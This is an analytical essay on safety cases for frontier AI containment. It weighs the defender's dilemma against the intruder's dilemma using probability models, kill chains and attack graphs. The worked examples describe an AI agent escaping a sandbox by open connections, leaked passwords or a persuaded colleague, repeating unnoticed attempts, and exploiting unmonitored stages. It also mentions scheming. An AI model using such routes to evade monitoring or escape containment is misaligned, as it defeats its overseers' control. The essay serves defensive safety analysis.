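# Does the defender's dilemma undermine safety cases that list every way an AI could escape?

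## What is a safety case, and how does one argue that every path is covered?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have had to write them for decades. AI developers and researchers have recently adopted the method for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Such a case may have to establish containment, which means keeping an AI system from acting on computers, networks or people it has not been given access to. A direct way to argue for containment is to list the paths, or sequences of steps that end in escape or serious misuse, and show that the developer has blocked each one.

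The defender's dilemma is the claim that a safety case listing every way an AI could escape must fail, because the defender has to stop every attack while the attacker needs to succeed only once. Others answer with the intruder's dilemma, the claim that an intruder has to get through every stage unnoticed because a single detection is enough for the defender.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given application in a given environment. This definition comes from a British defence standard. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) repeats it, and much of the AI literature has adopted it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope states which model, safeguards and users the case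 covers, and for how long. The objectives define "safe enough"; in the paper's example, the yearly probability of an event that kills a thousand people or more must stay below one in ten million. The arguments and evidence must show that the system meets the objectives, and the reviewer starts by assuming that it does not.

The basic unit of a safety case is the claim, a statement about the system or its surroundings that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of something observed, such as a test result. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim under investigation. The case forms a tree, with one top-level claim supported by successively smaller claims and evidence at the leaves.

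*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) gives an example of a step in the tree that looks sound but is incomplete. Engineers want to claim that their testing of a program was sound. They offer three supporting claims: they had a reliable way to judge whether each test passed, they followed a sound procedure, and the software they tested is the actual software. All three could be true and the testing could still be unsound for a fourth reason. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore add a "side claim" that the three conditions cover every threat to the soundness of the testing. The side claim needs its own evidence, which resembles a hazard analysis more than a test report.

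A defeater is a specific doubt that, if it holds, breaks a step of the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. Suppose a developer claims that an AI agent cannot reach the internet, and the evidence is a test in which every attempted connection failed. A log of a successful connection would be a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to think the claim is false. Finding that the test ran on an older configuration would be an undermining defeater, because it makes the evidence unreliable. Noticing that the test tried only direct connections, when the agent might go through another program that has access, would be an undercutting defeater, because the claim would not follow from the evidence even if the evidence were reliable.

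The developer can answer a defeater by showing that the doubt is mistaken, or by changing the system or the case so that the doubt no longer applies. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons either way, especially when dismissing a defeater, so that reviewers can check the reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby consider belief in the top-level claim justified only once people have dealt with every doubt they have identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Their standard allows known doubts to remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them, but doubts that nobody knows about undermine the case.

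### From nuclear power to frontier AI

Britain passed its first Nuclear Installations Act and set up a nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. Under the 1965 Act every nuclear plant needs a licence, and a standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case. Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002) traces how similar duties spread to other industries, usually after people had died. They reached chemical works after the Flixborough explosion of 1974 and the Seveso disaster of 1976, and offshore oil and gas after 167 men died on the Piper Alpha platform in 1988. In aviation, about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard diagram notation by 2014, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and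 Morgan, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases for AI a research programme in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI safety cases have lost the older industries' practice of building the case from the first design decisions through to decommissioning. Most AI cases instead justify a finished model at the moment of deployment.

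### The enumeration argument

Safety engineering has long relied on lists of hazards. According to Wilkinson, the main requirement of every safety case regime is for operators to show that they have identified and assessed all the relevant risks. In Britain, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require an oil platform's safety case to demonstrate that the operator has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) requires contractors to identify hazards "from all credible causes" within the agreed scope.

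*Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) illustrates the method with a train door. Engineers want to prevent the train from departing with its doors open, so they work backwards from that event to the combinations of failures that would cause it. Each combination is a critical path. One is a broken optical encoder together with faulty infrared sensors. The engineers eliminate that path by revising the design, in this case with more robust sensors, and then do the same for the others. Once they have eliminated all the critical paths, they conclude that they have dealt with the event.

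Carried over to AI, this becomes what can be called an enumeration argument. It has three premises:

1. These are the paths to harm.
2. Each of them is blocked.
3. No path that matters is missing from the list.

The conclusion is that the system is safe. The third premise is the completeness claim, a term already used in assurance cases for cars. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) attaches at least one completeness claim to every strategy for splitting a claim into parts, to ensure that the parts cover everything relevant and nothing else.

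Let *L* be the set of paths on the list and *M* the set of paths that matter. The second premise is that every path in *L* is blocked. The third is that *M* ⊆ *L*, meaning every path that matters is on the list. Together they imply that every path in *M* is blocked. If the second premise fails, a listed path is open. If the third fails, the system may be unsafe even if every block works, because a path that matters is not on the list. The first premise specifies *L* and ties it to the system in actual use. If a developer gives an agent a new tool after drawing up the list, the list is for the old system, and tests of the old blocks may no longer apply to the new one.

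Bloomfield and Rushby add that a step of this kind needs evidence that the claim "distributes" over the items, as well as evidence that the list is complete. A claim distributes if being safe against each item alone means being safe against all of them together. This would fail if, for example, blocking one path opened another.

All the premises must hold together, so small doubts about each add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyber misuse. They calculated that, if the components are independent, being 95% confident in the whole fragment requires 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in a judgement about uncertain future events, though they thought that several diverse arguments for the same claim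 might justify more confidence.

### Why the third premise is a different kind of claim

The second premise is a set of separate claims, each about one listed path. Engineers can attack the block on path four, for example, and if it fails, they know where the fault is and can repair it and test again. The completeness claim is about everything that is not on the list, so nobody can test it item by item. The evidence for it has to concern the search: who looked, by what method, for how long, and with how much knowledge of the system. Strengthening the blocks on listed paths adds no support for the completeness claim, and finding one unlisted path that matters refutes it.

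*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) drafts a safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its robots. The top-level claim is that the probability of unacceptable harm from the agent stays below 1 in 10,000 over three months. The draft divides this allowance among three sources of harm: 1 in 20,000 for human malice, 1 in 40,000 for mistakes, and 1 in 40,000 for scheming, in which the agent intentionally and covertly pursues an aim the company does not share. The sum of these allowances limits the total risk only if every possible harm falls under one of the three headings, because any other harm goes uncounted. The draft states this assumption as a condition that each split sends every harm scenario to exactly one branch. It also records a defeater against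 the assumption, which is that the rule has not yet been tested on paths with mixed causes.

One of the eighteen defeaters in Barrett and colleagues' table is that staff in the safety and security teams might use the agent against the rules without anyone noticing. The company knows about this path, and they suggest a remedy, perhaps more monitoring. Another defeater challenges the side claim that all residual risks have been identified, because continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rate this one as high in severity and add that more evidence or better arguments cannot solve it.

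The argument then depends on how a developer decides which paths matter. Engineers do not list every conceivable path. Gleirscher and Carlan include only combinations of comparatively high probability, and the defence standard covers only credible causes. For AI, this restriction is unavoidable because general-purpose systems have so many uses that, as Buhl and colleagues concede, assessing every risk scenario individually is virtually impossible. A developer therefore needs a rule for leaving paths out, such as a threshold of expected harm. Such a rule works well enough for paths that someone has thought of and rejected as too unlikely or too minor, but it cannot be applied to a path that nobody has thought of, because there is no estimate of its likelihood or harm to compare with the threshold.

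### Escape, misuse and the main kinds of argument

The adversary on an escape path is the AI itself, which takes the steps that lead out of its permitted environment, while the adversary on a misuse path is a person who uses the AI to do harm. Removing a password from the agent's files may close an escape path, and closing a customer's account may stop them from getting help with a cyberattack, but neither block works on the other kind of path.

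Some paths belong to both kinds. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) allows for AI systems that collaborate with bad actors, and the robotics case shows how easily such a path can be left off both lists. The robotics case left misuse to a separate safety case. A comparison with British government guidance on human insiders then showed that the draft covered neither an agent that influences employees for the worse nor one that opens the company's systems to an outside attacker. According to the robotics case, such gaps in a real project might indicate a failure in the choice of paths to study.

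Clymer and colleagues also supplied the usual classification of AI safety arguments. An inability argument is that a system is safe because it lacks a capability needed to cause serious harm. A safeguards argument, which they call a control argument, is that the system might be capable of serious harm but the measures around it prevent this. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause serious harm but reliably will not. They add a fourth kind for much more powerful systems, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of AI advisers they have reason to trust.

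The first two kinds usually contain an enumeration argument, even where the word "list" never appears. In the standard inability argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team (experts who play the attacker) identifies strategies for causing harm. It then designs simpler tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies should manage, and shows that the AI fails them even after being trained to do them. A safeguards argument follows the same steps with the protective measures switched on. Both arguments also depend on the red team being about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI will be. Clymer and colleagues admit that this could be difficult to justify, because the red team is unlikely to consider every strategy.

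Barrett and colleagues found a gap of this sort in a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming because it lacked stealth and awareness of its own situation, but nobody had proved that every path to harm requires both. The gap surprised them, since safety engineers normally list the hazards and paths first and then base the argument on that list. Barrett and colleagues also think that such arguments from inability will probably stop being viable for the most capable systems. If so, developers will have to rely more on safeguards, and therefore on lists of what the safeguards must stop. Anthropic already publishes lists of pathways to harm for its own models.

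### Ten routes out of a sandbox

In a simple example, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools) works in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the software inside it can reach). Its developer wants to claim that the agent will not act outside the sandbox during a stated period. The engineers have listed ten routes out, including a network connection left open, a flaw in the software that separates the sandbox from the machine it runs on, a password in a file, and a colleague who agrees to run the agent's program somewhere else. They have blocked all ten and tested each block.

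This case has three premises, which are the list of ten routes, a claim about each of the ten blocks, and the claim that there is no eleventh route that matters. The description does not specify how reliable each block is, how often the agent tries, whether two blocks share a weakness, how many further steps the agent must take after passing a block, whether anyone is watching while it takes them, or how likely an eleventh route is.

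## When does an attacker need only one success?

The developer of the ten-route sandbox needs all ten blocks to hold, because the agent can escape if any one fails. The defender's dilemma starts from this asymmetry, and the arithmetic is hard to dispute. How much the asymmetry matters depends on how likely each block is to fail and what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt.

### Where the saying comes from

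The best-known version comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). In 1984 the IRA bombed the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher survived. According to the republican newspaper An Phoblacht, the IRA told her in a statement that "we only have to be lucky once" and "you will have to be lucky always".

The statement is about repeated attempts on one target and does not mention a choice of weak points. It treats the outcome as all or nothing, although the bomb that missed Thatcher still killed five people. It also assumes that the IRA could keep trying. The organisation could send someone else, but police caught the man who had planted the bomb, and he went to prison, as the Irish Examiner's *Thatcher saved by signing one last document* recounts. The Irish Times' *Heavily infiltrated 'Real IRA' needs to 'get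 lucky' only once* describes a splinter group that, years later, still seemed intent on repeating its attacks until one worked, even though informers had penetrated it.

A similar idea was current in computer security by 2001. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* compared an information system to the Wild West, where outlaws could attack any settlement and the lawmen had to protect all of them. Howard and LeBlanc then made it a rule for programmers in *Writing Secure Code*. O'Reilly's contents list for the December 2002 edition includes a section called "The Attacker's Advantage and the Defender's Dilemma", which has four principles. The first is that "the defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point". The others are that the defender can defend only against known attacks, must be vigilant all the time while the attacker picks the moment, and has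 to play by the rules while the attacker does not.

Two of these principles bear directly on an enumeration argument. Having to defend all points makes it harder to show that every listed path is blocked, and the existence of unknown attacks casts doubt on the claim that the list is complete. But the principle about known attacks is too strong, because a good design can stop attacks that nobody has thought of. If a computer has no network hardware, for instance, an agent running on it cannot open a network connection, whatever technique it tries. The reviewer of the book, in an IEEE review also titled *Writing Secure Code*, gave this principle as an example of why security needs a "design basis".

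RAND, an American research organisation, later used the phrase as the title of a report, *The Defender's Dilemma* (Libicki, Ablon and Webb, 2015), although the saying itself never appears in the text. Libicki and colleagues interviewed 18 heads of information security, most of whom thought that attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. The report's model of cyberattacks is less one-sided, because an intruder who gets into one computer still has to use that access to do damage, and the defender has a second chance to prevent it.

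### The one-success formula

Suppose there are *n* routes out of a system, and an attacker who tries route *i* gets through with probability *pᵢ*. The block on that route holds with probability 1 − *pᵢ*. If the routes are independent, meaning that the result on one does not change the odds on another, the chance that every block holds is the product of these numbers. The chance of at least one breach is therefore

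P(breach) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*) = 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*).

If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. With a hundred such routes, it is 63%. If the routes are not independent, the chance still lies between the largest individual probability and the sum of them all. For the ten routes, that is between 1% and 10%.

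Libicki and colleagues use the same reasoning in their model. In the model's first year, each computer has a 0.03% chance of infection, and each phone or other connected device has half that chance. They calculate that attackers get into 11% of small organisations and 95% of very large ones. These results correspond to about 300 computers in a small organisation and 8,100 in a very large one, with half as many devices in each. Each machine is equally secure in both, so the whole difference comes from the number of machines.

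A defender with ten good blocks still has a 90% chance of no breach, but the formula sets a stricter standard for each block as the number of routes grows. To keep the total risk at 1%, a developer with ten routes must hold each one to about 0.1%, and a developer with a hundred routes must hold each to about 0.01%. To meet the yearly limit of one in ten million in Buhl and colleagues' example, a developer with ten routes to such a disaster would have to keep each one near one in a hundred million. Few tests could support a figure that low, so the dilemma is most serious for safety cases that promise very small risks.

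### Why the weakest route matters most

The formula assumes the attacker tries every route. An attacker with time for only one attempt will choose the best route, if they know which it is.

Suppose nine of the ten routes have a 0.1% chance of letting the agent through and the tenth has a 9.1% chance. The average is still 1%, which is how often an agent that picks a route at random gets out. An agent that knows where the weak block is gets out 9.1% of the time. A safety case that reported only the average would understate the risk from the better-informed agent by a factor of about nine.

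On the same figures, the developer should fix the weak block before improving the strong ones. If the agent tries all ten routes, its chance of getting out is 9.9%. Making the nine strong blocks perfect would lower this only to 9.1%, whereas halving the risk on the weak route would lower it to 5.4%.

The weakest route may also be an unlisted one, since nobody has deliberately blocked it.

### Repeated attempts and fixed flaws

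A hundred attempts on one route are equivalent to single attempts on a hundred routes only if each attempt is independent of the others. In that case, a 1% chance per attempt becomes a 63% chance of at least one success, and repetition can succeed by luck alone. For example, a colleague who refuses on Monday to run the agent's program somewhere else might agree on Friday when tired or in a hurry.

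A password left in a file is different because it is either there or not. More attempts won't find a password that isn't there. If there is one, the agent has to look in the right place, so another attempt helps only if it searches somewhere new.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the files contain a usable password, and that each new search has a 5% chance of finding it if it exists. The first search then has a 1% chance of success, the same as if the defence failed at random 1% of the time. After a hundred searches, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 19.9%, and it can never exceed 20%. With random failures, it would be 63% and would keep rising towards 100%. Most software flaws are fixed like the password, either present or absent, so the IRA's remark about luck describes them poorly.

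The defender can also make progress by searching first when a flaw is either there from the start or not there at all. If the developer runs the same hundred searches before the agent starts and finds nothing, the chance that a password is there falls from 20% to about 0.15%. This works when a flaw could be in only a few places and the developer's searches cover them, but a large program has far more places to look.

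### Anderson's bug example

Anderson imagines a contest over a large program such as Windows 2000. Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers in Belfast. Brian works for the army and has to learn of any bug before Paddy can use it. Anderson supposes the program has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to show up. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him the benefit of 10 million hours of testing a year.

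Paddy can use any bug. With a million of them to find, one turns up every 1,000 hours of testing on average, so he can expect to find one in his first year. Brian needs to find the particular bug that Paddy found. The chance that a given bug shows up within *t* hours of testing is 1 − e^(−*t*/10⁹), which is about 1% for Brian's 10 million hours. He therefore finds about 10,000 of the million bugs, but there is only a 1% chance that Paddy's is among them, even though Brian has done 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy.

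The paper instead gives Brian 100,000 bugs and a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. These figures are ten times too high for the 10 million hours of testing that Anderson states, though they would be about right for 100 million. He also writes that Brian will find the bug after ten years. With his stated inputs, the chance by then is only 9.5%, and even at 10% a year it would be about 65%. Paddy would have found about nine more bugs by then. These errors understate Anderson's argument, because the correct figures are worse for the defender.

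In this model, the attacker's advantage comes from the number of bugs. With *N* equally obscure bugs, finding any one of them takes on average 1/*N* as long as finding a particular one. The model also gives a reason to be wary of long lists in safety cases, because Brian could list 10,000 bugs that he had found and fixed and still have covered only 1% of the total.

Anderson considers whether the defender's position could be better than this. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, Paddy needs about 100,000 hours to find a useful one. He then has to recruit a hundred volunteers or trade information with other groups, but his side still does far less work than Brian's. A single fix might also remove many bugs. If half of them were stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate all of those. Removing half the bugs only doubles Paddy's search time, though a fix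 that removed nearly all of them could help Brian a great deal.

The third way out is to make the security-critical part of the system so small that people can find all its bugs. In the model, cutting the number of bugs from a million to a hundred would raise Paddy's average search time from one year to 10,000 years. Anderson doubted that software companies would do this, because a minimal system makes applications harder to write and drives developers to other platforms. An AI developer building a sandbox for its own agent faces less of this pressure, although an agent with fewer tools will be less useful.

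The assumption that most favours Paddy is that all bugs are equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, both sides will tend to find the easy ones first, so Brian's list will overlap more with Paddy's. Libicki and colleagues report that serious analysts expect a practically unlimited supply of flaws that get harder to find as people remove the easy ones. At a hacking contest in 2014, the winning team needed 60 million test cases to find one flaw in the Firefox browser.

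There is some evidence on how much the lists overlap. Libicki and colleagues estimate that if one person finds a flaw and nobody fixes it, someone else has about a 10% chance of finding it within a year. At that rate, half of such flaws would still be unknown to anyone else after six and a half years. They call this estimate rough and also cite research suggesting that someone else finds half of them within a period of up to ten months, which would give defenders a much better chance. Both figures predate AI systems that can search large amounts of code for flaws.

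Even when a defender finds a flaw, the people who need to know may not hear about it. Anderson describes an intelligence agency employee who finds a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect the country's own citizens, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on foreigners, and the agency gets credit for successful spying. Some of the testing that seems to help Brian may therefore help attackers.

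### What the saying needs to be true

The saying fully applies when one flaw is enough to cause the whole harm, attempts take little effort, failures go unpunished and the attacker can search for weak points. All four conditions hold for Paddy in Anderson's example. A single bug gets him the list of informers, he searches in his spare time, and he faces no penalty when a test finds no bug.

An attacker needs only one success if a single flaw is enough to cause the whole harm. If the attacker needs several flaws together, finding them all is less likely than finding any one of them. According to Libicki and colleagues, breaking out of a browser's sandbox often took a chain of three or four flaws. If an attacker had an independent 10% chance of finding each of three necessary flaws, the chance of finding all three would be 0.1%. The attacker may also have more to do after escaping, and the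 defender may detect them while they do it. Whether one flaw is enough depends partly on the claim in the safety case. One escape disproves a claim that an agent will never act outside its sandbox, but if the claim is that the agent will not cause a major disaster, an escape may be only the first step.

**Each attempt takes little effort or money.** An attacker who can make only one attempt on the ten equal routes has a 1% chance of success instead of 9.6%. Having many routes then helps only if some are weaker than others, because the attacker can pick the weakest. Attackers can also be put off if breaking in takes too much effort or money. Libicki and colleagues assume that hackers weigh the effort against the gain, so a system can deter most of them without being impenetrable. They make an exception for a state intelligence service determined to get into one particular organisation, because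 only a nearly impenetrable system would keep it out. An AI agent trying to leave its sandbox resembles the intelligence service because it cannot move on to an easier target. The agent also doesn't pay for the computing time it uses to try, because the developer does.

**Failures go unpunished.** Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and each failure ends the attacker's campaign with probability *d*. An attacker who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds or the campaign ends has a *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*) chance of success. If *p* is 1% and failures never end the campaign, the attacker is certain to succeed eventually. If one failure in ten ends it, the chance falls to about 9%, and if half do, to about 2%. The IRA could claim that it needed to be lucky only once because its campaign continued after a bomber was arrested. Similarly, shutting down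 one copy of an AI agent after a failed escape does little if other copies carry on with the same access. The developer would have to stop all of them or close the route.

**The attacker can search.** An attacker who can't find weak points has to guess, and so faces the average route instead of the weakest one. A flaw that stays the same between attempts is then much less dangerous to the defender, because repeated attempts help only if the attacker can use them to search for it. Searching is easiest in private. Libicki and colleagues note that attackers routinely test their malware against commercial antivirus products before using it, and that automated testing of a remote system makes too much noise to be practical. An agent in a closed sandbox may know the software from its training, but unless it can build a copy to practise on, it has to test its ideas on the developer's own machine,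 where the developer can record them. Someone who wants to misuse a publicly available model can experiment from one account after another and share what works, so the saying fits misuse better than escape on this condition.

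## When must an intruder succeed at every stage?

People who reject the defender's dilemma argue that an attacker often needs to succeed more than once, and that each further step gives the defender another chance to notice.

### The intruder's dilemma

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security trainer Richard Bejtlich (2009) contrasted two views. In the defender's dilemma, an intruder has to exploit only one victim to compromise a whole organisation. In the intruder's dilemma, the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of ..." to start responding. These indicators are traces of the intrusion, such as an unfamiliar program or an unexpected connection. Bejtlich argued that even one compromised computer leaves various traces, and that discovery becomes more likely as the intruder spreads to other machines.

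The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma can both be true of the same network. The defender's dilemma concerns alternative ways for an agent to get out of its sandbox, such as an open connection, a password in a file or a helpful colleague, any one of which would be enough. When the agent must instead complete several steps one after another without anyone noticing, it faces the intruder's dilemma.

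Bejtlich claims only that detecting an intruder lets the defender start a response. That response may still come too late. He added that detection depends on how much of the network the defender can see, and that security teams often see too little because other people own the computers. A developer who builds a sandbox usually controls the machine it runs on and can decide what to record.

### The kill chain

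*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) divides an intrusion into seven stages, known as a "kill chain". The intruder researches the target (reconnaissance), builds a malicious file (weaponization), sends it (delivery), gets its code to run (exploitation), installs a lasting way back in (installation) and opens a channel for remote orders (command and control). Only then can the intruder do what they came for, such as stealing data (actions on objectives). Hutchins and colleagues argued that because the intruder must complete all seven stages, "just one mitigation breaks the chain", and concluded that even well-funded, persistent intruders have no inherent advantage over defenders.

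Their evidence is a series of three emails that Lockheed Martin's security team intercepted in March 2009. The first carried a PDF that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet patched. The second came the next day from the same email address and carried the same malicious program. The third, on 23 March, carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew about, so a defence that relied on a list of known flaws would have missed it. The defenders blocked the third email because they recognised an internet address reused from the second attempt, and the encryption method, installer and backdoor used in both earlier ones.

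So a defence can stop an attack that uses an unlisted flaw if the attack must also pass through a stage the defender knows how to watch. But this is a single success, reported by people who were promoting the method. It also depended on the intruders reusing tools, which Hutchins and colleagues argue they have to do to keep their costs down. An intruder who replaced every tool at once would have left the defenders little to recognise.

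The seven stages also describe an intruder who starts outside the system. An AI agent in a sandbox is already running code on the developer's computer, so the developer can't count on stopping it at the delivery stage and must rely on the steps the agent still has to complete. Magonia's *The Defenders Dilemma is a Myth*, a blog post by a specialist in detecting intrusions, similarly argues that an intruder who can run code on a machine has not yet achieved their goal.

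### One formula for both sayings

Suppose the agent has to complete three stages: leave the sandbox, get into another machine on the developer's network that has an internet connection, and copy itself to a computer somewhere else. If it passes each stage with probability 0.2, and the stages do not share a weakness, the chance that one attempt succeeds is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Three rather poor defences would therefore together stop more than 99% of attempts.

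If nobody notices the failures, however, the agent can start over, so needing to pass every stage only delays it. After a hundred independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%.

Whether the agent can keep trying depends on how often the defender catches it. Let each attempt have three possible results:

- It succeeds, with probability *s*.
- The defender catches it and ends the campaign, with probability *d*.
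- It fails unnoticed, with probability 1 − *s* − *d*, and the agent tries again.

Let *P* be the chance that the agent eventually succeeds. After an unnoticed failure the agent is back where it started, so its chance from there is *P* again. Therefore

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s* − *d*)*P*,

which rearranges to

*P* = *s*/(*s* + *d*).

The result depends only on whether success or capture comes first, so unnoticed failures delay it without changing it. The formula is equivalent to the earlier one for a campaign that a failure might end, except that *d* is now the chance per attempt instead of per failure.

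With *s* fixed at 0.8%, the outcome ranges from near safety to certain escape:

| Chance of catching an attempt (*d*) | Chance of eventual success | Average number of attempts before the campaign ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8% | 5 |
| 2% | 29% | 36 |
| 0.8% | 50% | 63 |
| 0.2% | 80% | 100 |
| 0 | 100% | 125 |

The intruder's dilemma fairly describes the top row, where the agent will probably make a mistake that ends its campaign long before it gets through. As *d* falls to zero, the defender's dilemma returns, and the agent needs only one success however many stages there are.

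The eventual risk depends only on the ratio of *d* to *s*, so halving the agent's chance of success lowers the risk as much as doubling the chance of catching the agent. To keep the risk at 1%, *d* must be 99 times *s*. With three stages, the developer must catch 79% of all attempts. Adding a fourth stage that the agent also passes one time in five lowers *s* to 0.16%, so the developer needs to catch only 16%.

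The position of the alarm also matters. Suppose the developer can watch only one of the three stages, but catches every failure there. If that is the last stage, the agent can fail at the first two any number of times without being caught, so it will eventually reach the third, where it has a 20% chance of succeeding. If the developer watches the first stage instead, *d* is 80% and the agent's chance of ever escaping is about 1%. Hutchins and colleagues also urged defenders to move detection to earlier stages, though their main reason was to stop intruders before they had compromised anything.

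Catching an attempt does not always end a campaign. The intruders of March 2009 came back twice after Lockheed Martin had blocked them. Hutchins and colleagues expected such returns, and argued that repetition helps the defender, who learns something from each attempt. This is true if the defender learns quickly. Suppose no capture ends the campaign, but the defender learns enough from each failed attempt to halve the agent's chance on the next. The chances then run 0.8%, 0.4%, 0.2% and so on, and their sum never exceeds 1.6%. If the intruder learns faster than the defender, repetition helps the intruder instead. Hutchins and colleagues acknowledge that persistent intruders also adjust after each attempt, and base the defender's advantage on adapting sooner.

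### Many routes, each with several stages

In a real system, an agent might leave the sandbox by any of ten routes, each of which might take several steps. Security researchers represent this with an attack graph, a term that *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013) traces to work by Phillips and Swiler in 1998. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) defines a version in which each point is a state of the system and each arrow is a single action that takes the intruder from one state to another. An attack is any chain of arrows from a starting state to one in which the intruder has reached their goal.

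In Jha and colleagues' example, two computers sit behind a firewall, and an intruder outside wants full control of the one that holds a database. The intruder can take four kinds of action, some of which set off an alarm. A program works backwards from the goal and draws a graph of every chain of actions that leads to it. The graph is exhaustive only for the model the program was given, so any flaw missing from the model will also be missing from the graph.

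The graph shows the defender which stages several routes share. Microsoft's *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs* describes a server that hundreds of employees log in to. An intruder who controls that server can collect the passwords of two users who each administer a different workstation. Each workstation exposes the account of someone who administers the company's most valuable machine. A defender working from a list might protect one workstation and leave the route through the other open. Securing the shared server would close both routes, although an intruder who started elsewhere might still find a way in.

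A cut is a set of points that includes at least one point on every route. In a game-theoretic model that *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) analyses, the defender's best strategy is to guard the smallest cut between the starting points and the target. If every route passes through the same stage, that stage is a cut by itself.

The sandbox example shows how much such a stage helps the defender. Suppose there are ten separate routes, each with three stages that the agent passes one time in five, and the agent makes one attempt on each route. Its chance of getting through at least once is 7.7%. Halving its chance of passing one stage on one route lowers this only to 7.3%. Now suppose the third stage of every route is the same gateway, the only connection from the developer's network to the internet, and the agent gets one try at it. Its chance of success is 6.7%. Halving its chance of passing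 the gateway lowers this to 3.4%, because the improvement applies to all ten routes.

A shared stage also helps against routes that are not on the list. An agent that finds an eleventh way out of the sandbox still has to get through the gateway to reach the internet. The developer then relies on a narrower completeness claim, that no route bypasses the gateway. That claim may be easier to check, but it can be false, for example if a colleague agrees to run the agent's program on a home computer.

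In *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022), each arrow carries the chance that an intruder could exploit it, and each protective measure lowers that chance at some cost. Choosing the best measures is hard even without probabilities. Jha and colleagues proved that finding the smallest set of measures that blocks every attack is equivalent to a standard problem with no known efficient exact method, so they offered an approximate one.

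Large networks seldom have a convenient stage that every route passes through. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, studied Active Directory, the Microsoft system that most large companies use to manage accounts and permissions. Its graphs can have hundreds of thousands of points and millions of arrows. Ngo cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to the most critical accounts and machines. Administrators cannot remove some of the arrows because employees need those permissions to work, and new arrows appear whenever a senior administrator logs in to an ordinary computer. Where a route has to stay open, Ngo proposes placing decoys along it to expose intruders. An AI developer building a new sandbox has an easier task because it can include a shared gateway from the start. *Transform the Defender's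 Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* recommends building such choke points and counts them among the defender's strengths.

### How often and how fast defenders notice intruders

The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from the Google-owned security company Mandiant, covers its investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before anyone noticed, up from 11 days the year before. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs at the victim organisations, the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving one stealthy backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted an average of 393 days. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intruder, they could no longer find out how it had got in.

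Organisations found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, learned of it from an outside party in 34%, and learned of it from the attackers in the remaining 14%. In ransomware attacks, which lock up a victim's data until the victim pays, the attackers announced themselves 44% of the time, after passing every stage they needed to.

We can't estimate *d* from these figures, because Mandiant sees only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered and doesn't count failed attempts that nobody noticed. The true median could be longer than 14 days if many undetected intruders are still inside. But the figures do show that an intruder can leave traces for weeks or months before the single detection that the intruder's dilemma predicts.

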